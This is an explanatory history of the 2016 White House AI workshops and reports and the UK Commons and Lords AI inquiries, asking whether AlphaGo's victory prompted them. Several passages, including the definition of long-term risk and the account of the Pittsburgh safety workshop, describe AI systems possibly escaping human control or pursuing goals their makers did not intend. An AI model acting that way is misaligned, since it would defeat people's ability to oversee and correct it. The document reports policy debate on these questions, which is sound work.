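# The 2016 White House AI workshops and reports and the UK parliamentary inquiries into AI

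## The bodies, the timetable and the terms

Between March 2016 and April 2018 the White House and both houses of the UK Parliament examined artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for public policy. The White House, under President Barack Obama, held five public workshops in the summer of 2016. On 12 October that year it published a plan for federally funded research and a policy report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out the same day. The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, set up its own committee in 2017, and that inquiry ended with the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018).

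None of the three bodies found an agreed definition of AI. The Lords committee used the UK government's definition, which covers technologies that perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating between languages. The three bodies wrote mostly about AI of this everyday kind. Some scientists and industry leaders had also said publicly that AI might one day surpass people and escape their control, and each body had to consider that possibility.

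### What the bodies could do

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which ran the workshops, is the President's science office. Congress created it in 1976, three years after President Nixon abolished its predecessor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2016), a briefing for members of Congress, the director's primary function by law is to advise on scientific and technological questions that need attention at the highest level of government. The director also helps the White House budget office review every federal agency's research spending, which is the closest OSTP comes to controlling other agencies' money. OSTP could not write regulations, license products or pass laws. In March 2016 it had 117 people, 56 of them on loan from other agencies.

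The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which issued the October documents, coordinates science policy across federal departments. President Clinton established it in 1993 with *Executive Order 12881*, which The American Presidency Project reproduces. The President chairs the council, and the Vice President and cabinet secretaries are members, but the Congressional Research Service found that the President and cabinet rarely attend and that OSTP staff do the work with agency officials. Congress does not fund the NSTC directly. Participating agencies contributed roughly $12 million to $17 million a year between 2010 and 2013. Some experts considered the council's authority over those agencies too weak.

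The NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, formed in May 2016, produced the policy report. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, from the Department of Defense to the Social Security Administration, and seven White House offices. Working inside the executive branch had an advantage, because many of the agencies that would have to act on a recommendation were already represented on the subcommittee. But no rule obliged anyone to reply to the recommendations, Congress kept control of the budget, and Obama left office on 20 January 2017, 100 days after the report was published.

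A select committee of the UK Parliament is a cross-party group of members of the Commons or the Lords that advises the government but is not part of it. Serving ministers cannot sit on it. Its main power is to send for people, papers and records, according to *Select committees*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. However, it cannot compel a minister to appear, and it has little means of punishing anyone else who refuses. It also cannot introduce or amend laws. The government undertakes to reply to a committee within two months where possible, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, but may reject every recommendation.

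The Commons Science and Technology Committee had a standing brief to oversee the Government Office for Science, and AI was one of its several inquiries. The Lords committee was set up only to study AI and would dissolve once it had reported, so its members could not reconvene as a committee to check what ministers had done.

### The terms

**Narrow AI** handles one kind of task, such as playing a game, translating text or labelling images. At the first Commons hearing, recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Nick Jennings of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning gave two everyday examples, the algorithms that recommend friends on Facebook and voice recognition on a smartphone. A narrow system may beat every human at its task and still be useless at any other. The National Science and Technology Council thought success in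 one area did not carry over to others because each application seemed to need its own methods, so engineers could not simply extend one solution into general ability.

Much of the recent progress had come from machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from data instead of following rules that programmers write. Suppose a company wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. Its engineers collect past log-ins, label each as fraudulent or legitimate, and set some aside for testing. They choose a model, which is a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, and an objective function, which scores how well the model fits the remaining examples. They train the model by adjusting the parameters to raise the score, then test it on the log-ins they set aside. Deep learning, the technique behind the excitement of 2016, does this with many layers of simple units loosely based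 on neurons. Such a model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and engineers who know every one of them may still be unable to explain a particular decision. That difficulty already made the control of AI a practical subject in 2016, apart from any worry about machines more intelligent than people.

The National Science and Technology Council defined **general AI**, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. This definition depends only on the system's behaviour. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence similarly described a machine that could think with, or at least convincingly simulate, all the intellectual capacities of a human being. The Commons committee used the shorter phrase "akin to human intelligence".

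None of these definitions comes with a test, so forecasts that use them are hard to score. If a system surpassed people at most tasks but failed at a few, critics and enthusiasts could argue indefinitely about whether it covered "the full range". Nearly ten years later, peers were still asking for an agreed definition. In a Lords debate in January 2026, Camrose (2026), in *AI Systems*, put a shared definition of general AI first among three requirements for keeping the most advanced systems safe and controllable.

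**Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas general AI matches it. The wording has also changed since 2016. Tarassenko (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Debate*, told the Lords that the best definition comes from a Google DeepMind paper on general AI, which grades systems in five levels against human cognitive abilities, with level one measured against an unskilled person.

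An "intelligence explosion" is a proposed route from human-level AI to superintelligence. An AI good enough at designing AI could build a better system, which could build a better one still, and the cycle might carry machines far beyond human ability in a short time. The National Science and Technology Council thought it far from certain that such a rapid rise was likely or even possible. It described gradual progress past human level as another plausible outcome.

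**Long-term risk** is the risk that general AI or superintelligence escapes human control, with human extinction as the worst case. It does not strictly require an intelligence explosion, since a machine that people could neither understand nor overrule would be dangerous in charge of critical systems even if it had developed slowly. The term excludes failures of narrow AI, such as a self-driving car that misreads a road or a biased sentencing tool, as well as job losses and people's deliberate misuse of AI. The risk is called "long-term" because most experts in 2016 expected general AI to be decades away, but the definition does not set a date.

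### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by the London company Google DeepMind, was an impressive example of narrow AI. Go is an ancient Chinese board game in which two players compete to surround territory. Its rules are simple, but it has a larger board than chess and more moves to consider at each turn, and many researchers had regarded it as an unsolved "grand challenge". Google DeepMind described the program in the journal *Nature* in January 2016. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the game's great champions, 4–1 in a five-game match that ended on 15 March. The company told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the program could not yet do anything except play Go. The victory was therefore direct evidence of how fast narrow AI was improving, but much weaker evidence about general AI.

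### The timetable

The Commons inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, a week after AlphaGo's last game, according to UK Parliament's database entry *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The White House announced its workshops six weeks later; Darrow (2016) reported the announcement on 3 May in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*. The next day the legal blog Inside Privacy (2016) listed four workshops; a fifth, in Palo Alto, was added later. OSTP also issued a Request for Information, a federal agency's public call for written comments. In September two OSTP officials, Felten and Lyons (2016), announced the release of the 161 responses. The White House published a further report in December, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

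UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence appointed by House of Lords* (2017) gives the date the Lords appointed the committee. The UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018) is the formal reply to the committee.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2016 | AlphaGo completes its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee |
| 22 March 2016 | Commons inquiry opens | UK Parliament |
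| 3 May 2016 | White House announces workshops and a new NSTC subcommittee | Darrow; Inside Privacy |
| 24 May 2016 | First workshop, in Seattle; first Commons hearing | National Science and Technology Council; House of Commons Science and Technology Committee |
| 7 June 2016 | Workshop in Washington, DC | National Science and Technology Council |
| 23 June 2016 | Workshop in Palo Alto | National Science and Technology Council |
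| 28 June 2016 | Workshop in Pittsburgh | National Science and Technology Council |
| 7 July 2016 | Workshop in New York | National Science and Technology Council |
| 6 September 2016 | OSTP publishes 161 public comments | Felten and Lyons |
| 12 October 2016 | White House policy report and research plan; Commons report | National Science and Technology Council; House of Commons Science and Technology Committee |
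| 20 December 2016 | White House report on automation and the economy | Executive Office of the President |
| 16 January 2017 | UK government response to the Commons report | UK Parliament |
| 29 June 2017 | Lords appoints its AI committee | UK Parliament |
| 19 July 2017 | Lords committee calls for evidence | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
| 16 April 2018 | Lords report | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
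| 28 June 2018 | UK government response to the Lords report | UK government |

The American and British calendars coincided on 24 May, 28 June and 12 October. On 28 June, the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control took place on the same day as the second session of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). The MPs knew about the workshops and mentioned them in their report. But they agreed their text on 13 September, a month before the White House published, so they cannot have borrowed from the finished American report. Where the two October reports agree, the more likely reason is that both drew on similar experts.

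Ministers missed the two-month target both times. The Commons committee waited 96 days for its reply and the Lords committee 73. The delay mattered more to the Commons committee because its inquiry closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. Commons select committees cease to exist at a dissolution, so the MPs had only about fifteen weeks after the reply to press the government on it.

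### Three measures

Three questions give a fairer comparison of these reports than page counts do: which passages discuss long-term risk, which recommendations follow from those passages, and what money or body anyone assigned to the work. None of these bodies could legislate or regulate, so the number of pages they wrote about a danger is a poor guide to what they did about it.

A passage counts if it concerns general AI, superintelligence, or the loss of human control over either. The word "safety" alone is not enough. Both October reports have a section headed "Safety and Control", but officials and MPs used that phrase in large part to mean testing ordinary software, such as the program that steers a driverless car.

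A recommendation counts if it asks somebody to act on long-term risk, or if the report gives that risk as a reason for it. Advice to publish more government data for AI research does not count. Calls for general research on AI safety, or for officials to monitor progress in the field, are borderline. They might help with long-term risk even if they were made for other reasons, so the stated reason matters as much as the action. A report with no recommendation on long-term risk also needs careful reading, because the risk may have been ignored, or it may have been considered and judged to need no separate policy.

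Here, "money" means a sum that a government committed, and "body" means an organisation whose remit includes long-term risk. A new AI council or research programme counts only to the extent that it was asked to work on that risk. The reports alone cannot show whether governments provided either, because advisers do not control budgets. The evidence is in the government responses, later spending, and what the new organisations went on to do.

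## How the initiatives began and what part AlphaGo played

The White House announced its workshops seven weeks after AlphaGo's victory, and the Commons inquiry had opened even sooner. The match may have prompted both, in the sense that neither would have happened in 2016 without it. It may instead have hastened work that officials and MPs would have taken up anyway, or it may only have given people who were already writing about AI a famous and recent example.

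If AlphaGo caused an initiative, planning should have begun after the news of AlphaGo, with little earlier work to build on. If it hastened one, earlier work should exist, with some sign that it sped up in the spring of 2016. If AlphaGo was only an example, the text need only mention it. The organisers' own explanations also matter, but officials tend to give reasons that sound suitable for a policy, so they may not mention a board game even if it influenced them.

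In late January 2016 Google DeepMind revealed in *Nature* that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol from 9 to 15 March. An official who reacted to the January news would have had about fourteen weeks before the White House announcement, compared with about seven for one who waited until the match ended.

### The reasons the White House gave

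Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, announced the workshops on 3 May 2016. His announcement appears on Robohub as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). After years of steady but slow progress, Felten wrote, "a series of breakthroughs in the research community and industry" had recently spurred momentum and investment in AI. He did not name the breakthroughs, but "a series" suggests he meant more than AlphaGo, which was the best-known one that spring and which many readers must have thought of. He went on to list practical benefits, such as finding patterns in medical data, tailoring lessons to each student and self-driving cars. He also warned about jobs, safety, regulation and AI systems that behave in surprising ways.

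Reporters covering the announcement did not connect it with AlphaGo either. FedScoop's *White House studying benefits and risks of AI* mentioned it alongside Elon Musk's suggestion that AI might threaten humanity's existence and a warning the week before from Arati Prabhakar, who directed DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Prabhakar said that the best image-recognition systems beat most people on average but made mistakes that "no human would ever" make. In *Fortune*, Darrow wrote about surgery, factory work, lost jobs and autonomous weapons.

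Felten gave a fuller explanation a year later in Princeton University's interview *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017). He called himself the "quarterback" of the AI initiative and said it was probably what he had spent most time on. He gave three motives for the reports. Companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important subject they worked on. Researchers were describing machines that could do things that had seemed far off fifteen or twenty years earlier. Finally, people including Stephen Hawking and Musk had talked publicly about a superhumanly intelligent machine that might take control of humanity's future. Felten remembered this last idea as "being in the air" and said there was an institutional sense that the government ought to look into it.

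Felten's later account is the best single piece of evidence about the White House's motives, because he ran the project. His May 2016 announcement did not mention Hawking, Musk or the loss of human control, yet a year later he listed that fear as one of three reasons for acting. Since the announcement left out one of the reasons, AlphaGo's absence from it is only weak evidence that AlphaGo played no part.

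AlphaGo's absence from the interview is harder to dismiss. By April 2017 Felten had left the government and had no obvious reason to avoid the subject. He gave image recognition, translation and self-driving cars as examples of tasks that AI had unexpectedly mastered, and AlphaGo would have fitted the list. Felten may have had it in mind as one advance among many, but he would probably have mentioned it if it had prompted the whole project.

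### The argument about superintelligence, 2014–2015

The public talk that Felten remembered was well under way before anyone outside Google DeepMind had heard of AlphaGo. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than themselves, and that such a machine could destroy humanity while pursuing a goal its makers had given it. The same year Hawking and three other scientists published an article warning against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. In October Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

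In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many leading AI researchers, including the founders of DeepMind. Musk gave $10 million for this research. The letter was much milder than the headlines of the previous autumn. Its call for research was the sort of request a government science office can act on, and it came partly from the people who were building the technology.

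In the White House report, the National Science and Technology Council observed that recent statements by influential industry leaders had drawn attention to the fear of losing control to machines. It also cited the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as one of several attempts by experts to predict the future of their field. This evidence suggests that worry about superintelligence is more likely than AlphaGo to have helped start the American initiative.

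Public alarm explains why officials thought AI deserved attention, but something else must explain why they took it up when they did. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk had all spoken out by the end of 2014, and the White House did not announce anything until May 2016. If alarm was enough to make the government act, it could have acted a year earlier.

### Earlier federal work

The Obama administration had been studying related subjects for two years. In May 2014 the White House published a report on "big data", the collection and analysis of very large data sets, and the President's science advisers published another on big data and privacy. A third report, on algorithms, opportunity and civil rights, followed in May 2016, the month of the AI announcement. In their covering letter to the AI report, the President's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, described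 it as building on all three.

The AI initiative and the earlier big-data work were connected in substance. Machine learning needs large amounts of data, and the National Science and Technology Council noted that AI researchers had invented many of the methods that people now called big data. Both also raised concerns about fairness, since a bank or court that uses software to make decisions about people can treat them unfairly whether the software is sold as "big data" or as "AI". The council described justice, fairness and accountability as a common theme of the workshops on law, social good and economic effects, and traced the issue back to the 2014 report. It did not include the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, which had a weaker link to the big-data work and fits more easily with the public argument about whether people could keep control of advanced machines.

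Other parts of the government had been dealing with AI for longer. A Department of Defense directive of November 2012 required senior officials to approve any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force on its own, before formal development and again before use. International talks on such weapons began in 2014, and the United States took part. On 14 January 2016, two weeks before the *Nature* article, the Department of Transportation announced that the President's next budget would seek nearly $4 billion for automated and connected vehicles. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

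This earlier work shows that the government was not ignoring AI before AlphaGo. But before May 2016 different offices handled the work on data, weapons, cars and research, and the White House had not brought it together under the name of AI, with public meetings and a committee of its own. AlphaGo could still have prompted someone to do that.

### Whether seven weeks was long enough

By 3 May OSTP had subjects and co-hosts for workshops in four cities, and Darrow could already name some of the speakers, including Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab (2016) announced the Seattle workshop that day as a free event that required registration. The New York workshop had a date, a hall and five themes, and Robohub reported that Google and Microsoft Research were supporting it. The new NSTC subcommittee was due to meet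 the following week.

Someone must first have proposed the initiative and got approval from senior staff. The National Economic Council, the President's economic policy office, had to agree to co-host two of the events. Then OSTP had to find willing universities, settle dates and venues, and invite busy speakers. Two to four months is a reasonable estimate for arranging four events at once, which would put the start of planning between early January and early March, before the first game against Lee Sedol.

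This is only an estimate, and its later end falls within a week of the match. The White House could also move quickly, since it added the Palo Alto workshop after the May announcement and held it within about seven weeks. That workshop was easier to arrange because OSTP and Stanford University attached it to an existing event, the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, and they may have been planning it privately before May. Even so, it is a reason not to rule out seven weeks. The timing makes it somewhat unlikely that the match started the planning, but it is almost no evidence against the January news, which fits the estimate well.

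Felten did not date the first planning meeting in either of his accounts, and the Tech Policy Lab did not say when the White House had approached it. Felten did say that the administration began its AI initiative after he joined the White House, around the time in spring 2015 when officials discovered a huge theft of government personnel records. Until February 2016 he was also working on the government's response to that theft, a national cybersecurity plan that Obama announced in the middle of the month. Felten was a computer scientist who had just finished a large project, so he might well have turned to AI in late February whether or not AlphaGo influenced him.

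The electoral calendar may also explain the timing. Obama had to leave office in January 2017, and Felten promised a report by the end of 2016 and further work "between now and the end of the Administration". The meetings would take several months and the writing several more, so this White House could not have started much later than the spring of 2016. That deadline would account for the delay after the warnings of 2014 even if AlphaGo's match had no influence.

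According to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, the new subcommittee ordered the plan on 15 June 2016, after two of the workshops had taken place. Whatever started the initiative as a whole therefore also led to the plan.

### The failed evidence check

The British MPs stated their motive more directly. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee ran a programme of "evidence checks", in which it asked the government to set out the evidence behind particular policies. It asked for a short statement on AI policy, which the government was unable to produce. The MPs wrote in paragraph 8 of their report that they decided to examine robotics and AI after this failure.

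This is the only document from the American or British initiatives that identifies a specific event that led to a decision to begin, and the event is not AlphaGo. The statement deserves considerable weight because it comes from the people who made the decision, in a report the committee formally agreed, and the government could have disputed the embarrassing fact it contains. Select committees also typically act for this kind of reason, when a department cannot explain its policy.

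The order of events supports the MPs' account. Before it opened the inquiry on 22 March, the committee had to send its request, wait for an answer, find it inadequate, choose AI as a subject and draft questions for witnesses. Those steps would hardly fit into the week after AlphaGo's last game, or even the two weeks after its first. However, the MPs did not give the date of their request. If they sent it in February, the *Nature* article might have influenced their decision to ask about AI.

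The committee opened its inquiry by asking for evidence on the effect of robotics and AI on jobs and skills, whether the UK was exploiting the economic and social opportunities, whether research funding would keep the country at the forefront, and the social, legal and ethical issues. These questions do not look like a response to AlphaGo, since they would have made as much sense in 2015. MPs startled by the match might have asked how fast AI was improving or how far it could go.

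The MPs also argued more generally that policymakers usually study a new technology too late to influence it, and they hoped their own inquiry was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". They cited a government bill on driverless vehicles and the White House workshops as signs that the subject had become mainstream. The bill and the workshops both came in May, too late to have prompted the inquiry, but they show what the committee thought made AI urgent. That part of the report does not mention AlphaGo.

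### British work before the match

The committee's interest in robotics had a longer history, much of it concerning a promise that ministers did not keep. According to the MPs, the government named "robotics and autonomous systems" in 2013 (2012, according to UK Parliament) as one of eight great technologies in which it expected the UK to lead the world. A group of academics and industrialists, supported by the government's innovation agency, published a national strategy in July 2014. The strategy made eight recommendations, including a leadership council drawn from industry, universities and government to oversee the work.

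Greg Clark, then the science minister, accepted that recommendation in March 2015. A general election followed in May, and the council was never set up. Rob Buckingham, who helped write the strategy, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that there had been "a change of Government and a slight change of direction". When the committee asked what had happened, the government replied that circumstances had changed, and mentioned a cross-government meeting of senior officials and a new robotics lead in the business department.

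This history occupies a large part of the inquiry. The background note on the inquiry's UK Parliament page covers only the robotics strategy and related developments up to 2015. In the final report, the chapter on robotics research, funding and leadership takes up paragraphs 75 to 99, a quarter of the total. AlphaGo is a program with no robotic body, so a committee that wanted to investigate it had no particular reason to put robotics first in the inquiry's title.

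Like the White House, the MPs came to AI through big data. In an earlier inquiry, *The big data dilemma*, they looked at privacy, consent and automated decisions about people, and recommended a Council of Data Ethics. The government accepted the recommendation and was setting up the council during the AI inquiry. Many of the concerns in the AI report, such as hidden bias and patients' control over their medical records, continue that earlier work.

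People outside Parliament were already calling for new institutions. Nesta, a British foundation that promotes innovation, published a paper on machine learning in July 2015. In February 2016 its chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing expert body that the government had already abolished. He complained that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The MPs quoted this and recommended a standing commission on AI.

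Mulgan's proposal, which contained the main idea in the Commons report, came out after the *Nature* article but before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The robotics strategy, the unkept promise and the big-data inquiry predated both the article and the match. Given these and the failed evidence check, it is very unlikely that the MPs would have ignored AI if AlphaGo had lost. It is less certain whether they would have begun in March or waited until the summer.

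### The Lords committee

The House of Lords appointed its AI committee on 29 June 2017, more than fifteen months after the AlphaGo match. Members propose subjects for such committees, and the House chooses among them on the advice of its Liaison Committee, a group of senior peers. The House asked this committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI, but that remit does not state who suggested the subject or why.

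By then the peers could read the Commons report, three White House documents and the government's reply to the MPs. AlphaGo was also back in the news. In May 2017, a month before the committee was set up, it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. The match is unlikely to have led to the committee, which grew out of members' proposals, and only the timing connects the two.

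AlphaGo might have influenced the Lords inquiry indirectly by hastening the Commons inquiry, which could in turn have encouraged peers to look at the subject more broadly. Both steps are uncertain, and by the summer of 2017 AI was attracting so much investment and press coverage that the Lords would probably have held an inquiry anyway.

### AlphaGo in the two October reports

The Commons report mentions AlphaGo thirteen times, excluding web addresses, with six mentions in the main text, two in footnotes, and five in an annex about the MPs' visit to Google DeepMind. The report begins with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who asked in 1950 whether machines could think and suggested they could start competing with people at chess. The third paragraph uses AlphaGo to show how far machines have progressed at board games.

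The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that AlphaGo's success "marked a watershed moment" in the development of AI. This is the strongest claim for the match in either report. The only source the MPs cited for it was written evidence from Google DeepMind, which had an obvious interest in presenting its own program as important. In the next paragraph they used AlphaGo to make almost the opposite point, that current AI was narrow. One of the two footnotes cites an article called "Why AlphaGo is not AI".

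In paragraph 43, the MPs used the match to discuss whether people can understand the decisions that AI systems make. In one game AlphaGo played a move so unusual that commentators thought it had malfunctioned, but it went on to win. The program could not explain the move, and the MPs wrote that people could not fully reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told them that nobody really knew how the machine was better than the best human player. The MPs concluded that this does not matter in a game, but that a patient may want to know why a computer has recommended a treatment.

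The AlphaGo match gave the committee a clear example of a serious problem. But several witnesses raised the same problem in connection with medicine, finance and the law, so the MPs would have learned of it without AlphaGo. The MPs did not mention the program in their summary, conclusions or recommendations.

The name AlphaGo does not appear in the White House report's text, footnotes or references. DeepMind appears once, in a footnote on autonomous weapons, as one of the organisations that had sent comments to OSTP. In its short history of AI, the National Science and Technology Council cited other successes: the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, the research behind Apple's assistant Siri, and self-driving cars in competitions run by DARPA. The report's main example of recent progress was a test of labelling photographs. The best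 program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for humans.

Seven months after AlphaGo's victory, officials writing about machines beating people at games cited a chess match from nineteen years earlier instead. They had time to include AlphaGo, since they cited articles from as late as September 2016. They may have left it out partly from national pride. Every success in their history came from an American company or a US government programme, and the same chapter credits federal money with supporting most of the field's early research. A program from London, even one with an American owner, would not have helped that argument. The omission is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo was unimportant to the story the officials wanted to tell, but much weaker evidence about why they began the work.

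### How strong the case is

The best argument that AlphaGo played a part is the timing. Warnings about superintelligence, studies of big data and plans for robotics had existed for one to three years without leading to a dedicated inquiry into AI in either the US or the UK. Then two inquiries began within two months of the match. The earlier conditions cannot explain this sudden change, but a surprising event can. Its influence also wouldn't have to appear in the documents. The victory might have helped an official persuade a busy superior, or a clerk persuade a committee of MPs, without anyone thinking to record it.

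Events other than AlphaGo could also explain why the initiatives began in the spring of 2016. In Britain, the government had failed the evidence check, and the MPs gave this as their reason in print. In Washington, Felten had finished the cybersecurity plan and Obama had entered his last year in office. By contrast, no organiser of any of the three initiatives is on record as naming AlphaGo as a reason. The timing is also less remarkable than it looks, because AI was advancing on so many fronts that almost any starting date in 2015 or 2016 would have fallen within a few weeks of some well-publicised success.

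AlphaGo probably did not cause either the Commons inquiry or the White House initiative, though the evidence is weaker for the White House initiative. It may have hastened either one. The Commons report used AlphaGo as an example, but the White House report did not.

Private records could settle much of this. On the US side, the most useful would be the first emails that Felten, his colleague Terah Lyons and Tom Kalil, a deputy director of OSTP, exchanged about the workshops, and early drafts of the subcommittee's charter. A plan dated before the *Nature* article would rule out AlphaGo as the cause, while one from February would rule out only the match. The workshops' co-hosts may hold the same information. One of them, the University of Washington, is a state institution, so people can request its correspondence under the state's public records law.

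The decisive papers on how the Commons inquiry began are the committee's request for a statement on AI policy, the government's inadequate answer, and the private minutes of the meeting where MPs chose the subject. For the Lords inquiry, they are the proposals that members sent to the Liaison Committee.

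## The White House workshops and public consultation, May to September 2016

The five workshops ran from 24 May to 7 July 2016. The National Science and Technology Council counted more than 2,000 people at the workshops, plus an international online audience that included more than 3,500 viewers for the Washington event alone. The universities and associations that helped run the workshops also held separate meetings, which government staff attended. Most of the public talks were about present or near-future uses of AI. Long-term risk came up occasionally, often when a speaker was explaining why other problems should come first.

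### Seattle, Washington and Palo Alto

OSTP held the first workshop, on law and governance, with the National Economic Council and the University of Washington. The audience filled an auditorium at the university's law school, as Boyle reported in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW* (2016). The main question was whether the government should regulate AI. Felten said the government was nowhere near regulating AI broadly, but that the challenge was to keep it "safe, controllable, and predictable as it gets smarter". Ryan Calo, a law professor who helped organise the event, said the government could also influence AI through other means, such as its purchasing power and coordination between agencies. Both remarks appear in MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016).

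The keynote speaker, Oren Etzioni, ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. According to Conn's (2016) account for the Future of Life Institute, *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, he argued that there would be ample time to deal with general AI later and that people should concentrate on jobs and privacy for now. When an audience member questioned him, Etzioni accepted that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it became more complex. Researchers who worry about long-term risk start from the same observation, so his disagreement with them was at least partly about timing.

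Other speakers were more concerned with what people would do with AI. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School said the problem was people using technology to oppress other people in finance, criminal justice and education. Several academics wanted the law to treat companies that collect large amounts of data as "information fiduciaries", which would owe a duty of good faith to the people the data describes, much as a lawyer does to a client. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, proposed that each maker of driverless cars argue publicly that its cars were safe, choose its own measures of safety and then monitor them for as long as the cars were in use.

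The Washington workshop on 7 June was about AI for social good. OSTP's partners were the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, and the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists plan long-range research. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, list its themes as cities, the environment, health and public welfare. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Lynn Overmann of OSTP gave the two keynotes, and Overmann's was on criminal justice. Milind Tambe described using game theory to plan patrols against poachers in Uganda and Malaysia. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, warned that volunteer birdwatchers go where they expect to find birds and police patrol where they expect to find criminals, so a program that learns from either group's records will inherit that group's bias.

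Stephen Smith told the same meeting about traffic lights that anticipate traffic instead of reacting to it. An early version of his system had the sensible goal of moving cars quickly but failed to take pedestrians into account. Conn pointed out that a similar omission could be much more serious in a more powerful system.

More than 300 people attended the Palo Alto workshop, which OSTP held with Stanford University on the evening of 23 June. According to Stanford News' *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016), it lasted four hours and had 15 speakers. Two Stanford professors co-chaired it: Russ Altman, who worked in bioengineering and medicine, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist. Li asked whether AI would become a force of destruction or a source of hope, and said the answer depended partly on bringing more women into computer science. Megan Smith,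 the US chief technology officer, gave the government's keynote.

The meeting also showcased Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which the university had set up to follow the field. Barbara Grosz of Harvard said that the study's first report would cover everyday uses of AI in cities, such as transport and public safety, up to 2030.

### Safety and control in Pittsburgh

OSTP held the fourth workshop with Carnegie Mellon University on 28 June. It was the only one mainly about safety and control. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 technical experts, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists them in four groups. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon opened the first session, followed by John Launchbury of DARPA, Jason Matheny of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence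 agencies, and Andy Grotto of the National Security Council. The second session, on learning algorithms, included Dietterich and Claire Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley. Jeannette Wing of Microsoft and Sarah Loos of Google spoke in the third, on mathematical models and reasoning. Engineers from companies including Uber and the car-parts maker ZF discussed the safety of whole systems in the last session.

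Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), explains what the organisers meant by safety with the example of an autonomous car driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. Engineers cannot foresee everything the car will meet. Making it safe is harder if the car keeps learning, because its behaviour may change after they have tested it, and harder again if it has to deal with other machines that are also learning. "Control" in this sense means that the car does what its makers and passengers expect. The announcement does not mention general AI or superintelligence.

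Most of the discussion in Pittsburgh about losing control of general AI took place on 27 June, when Carnegie Mellon held a separate technical workshop to prepare for the public one the next day. The speakers included Felten, Horvitz, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, and Dario Amodei of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. According to notes published by someone who attended both days, Horvitz told the audience that scientists would have to engage with public fears of superintelligence and with the experts who shared them, which amused some listeners. Mallah explained that a machine with a complex goal might adopt intermediate goals that its makers had not intended, and that a small error in its values could have very bad results. Nobody asked him about these points in the panel that followed.

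Several speakers worried more about how the public would react to an accident. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon argued that AI could soon save many lives, but that a single accident might frighten people into stopping the research. Grotto made a similar point on 28 June about genetically modified crops, which Europeans had largely rejected despite their benefits. On this view, talk of machines taking over was hazardous because it could make the public less willing to accept useful technology.

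The attendee had the impression that most participants did not take long-term risk seriously. This is one person's judgement, based partly on conversations with about a dozen people. But the attendee was interested in superintelligence and picked out remarks about it, so the notes probably exaggerate how much of the meeting it took up. The public programme also supports the impression, because none of its four session titles mentions general AI.

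According to the same notes, Felten thought of the safety conference in 2015, before AlphaGo was in the news. If that is right, this part of the series did not begin with AlphaGo.

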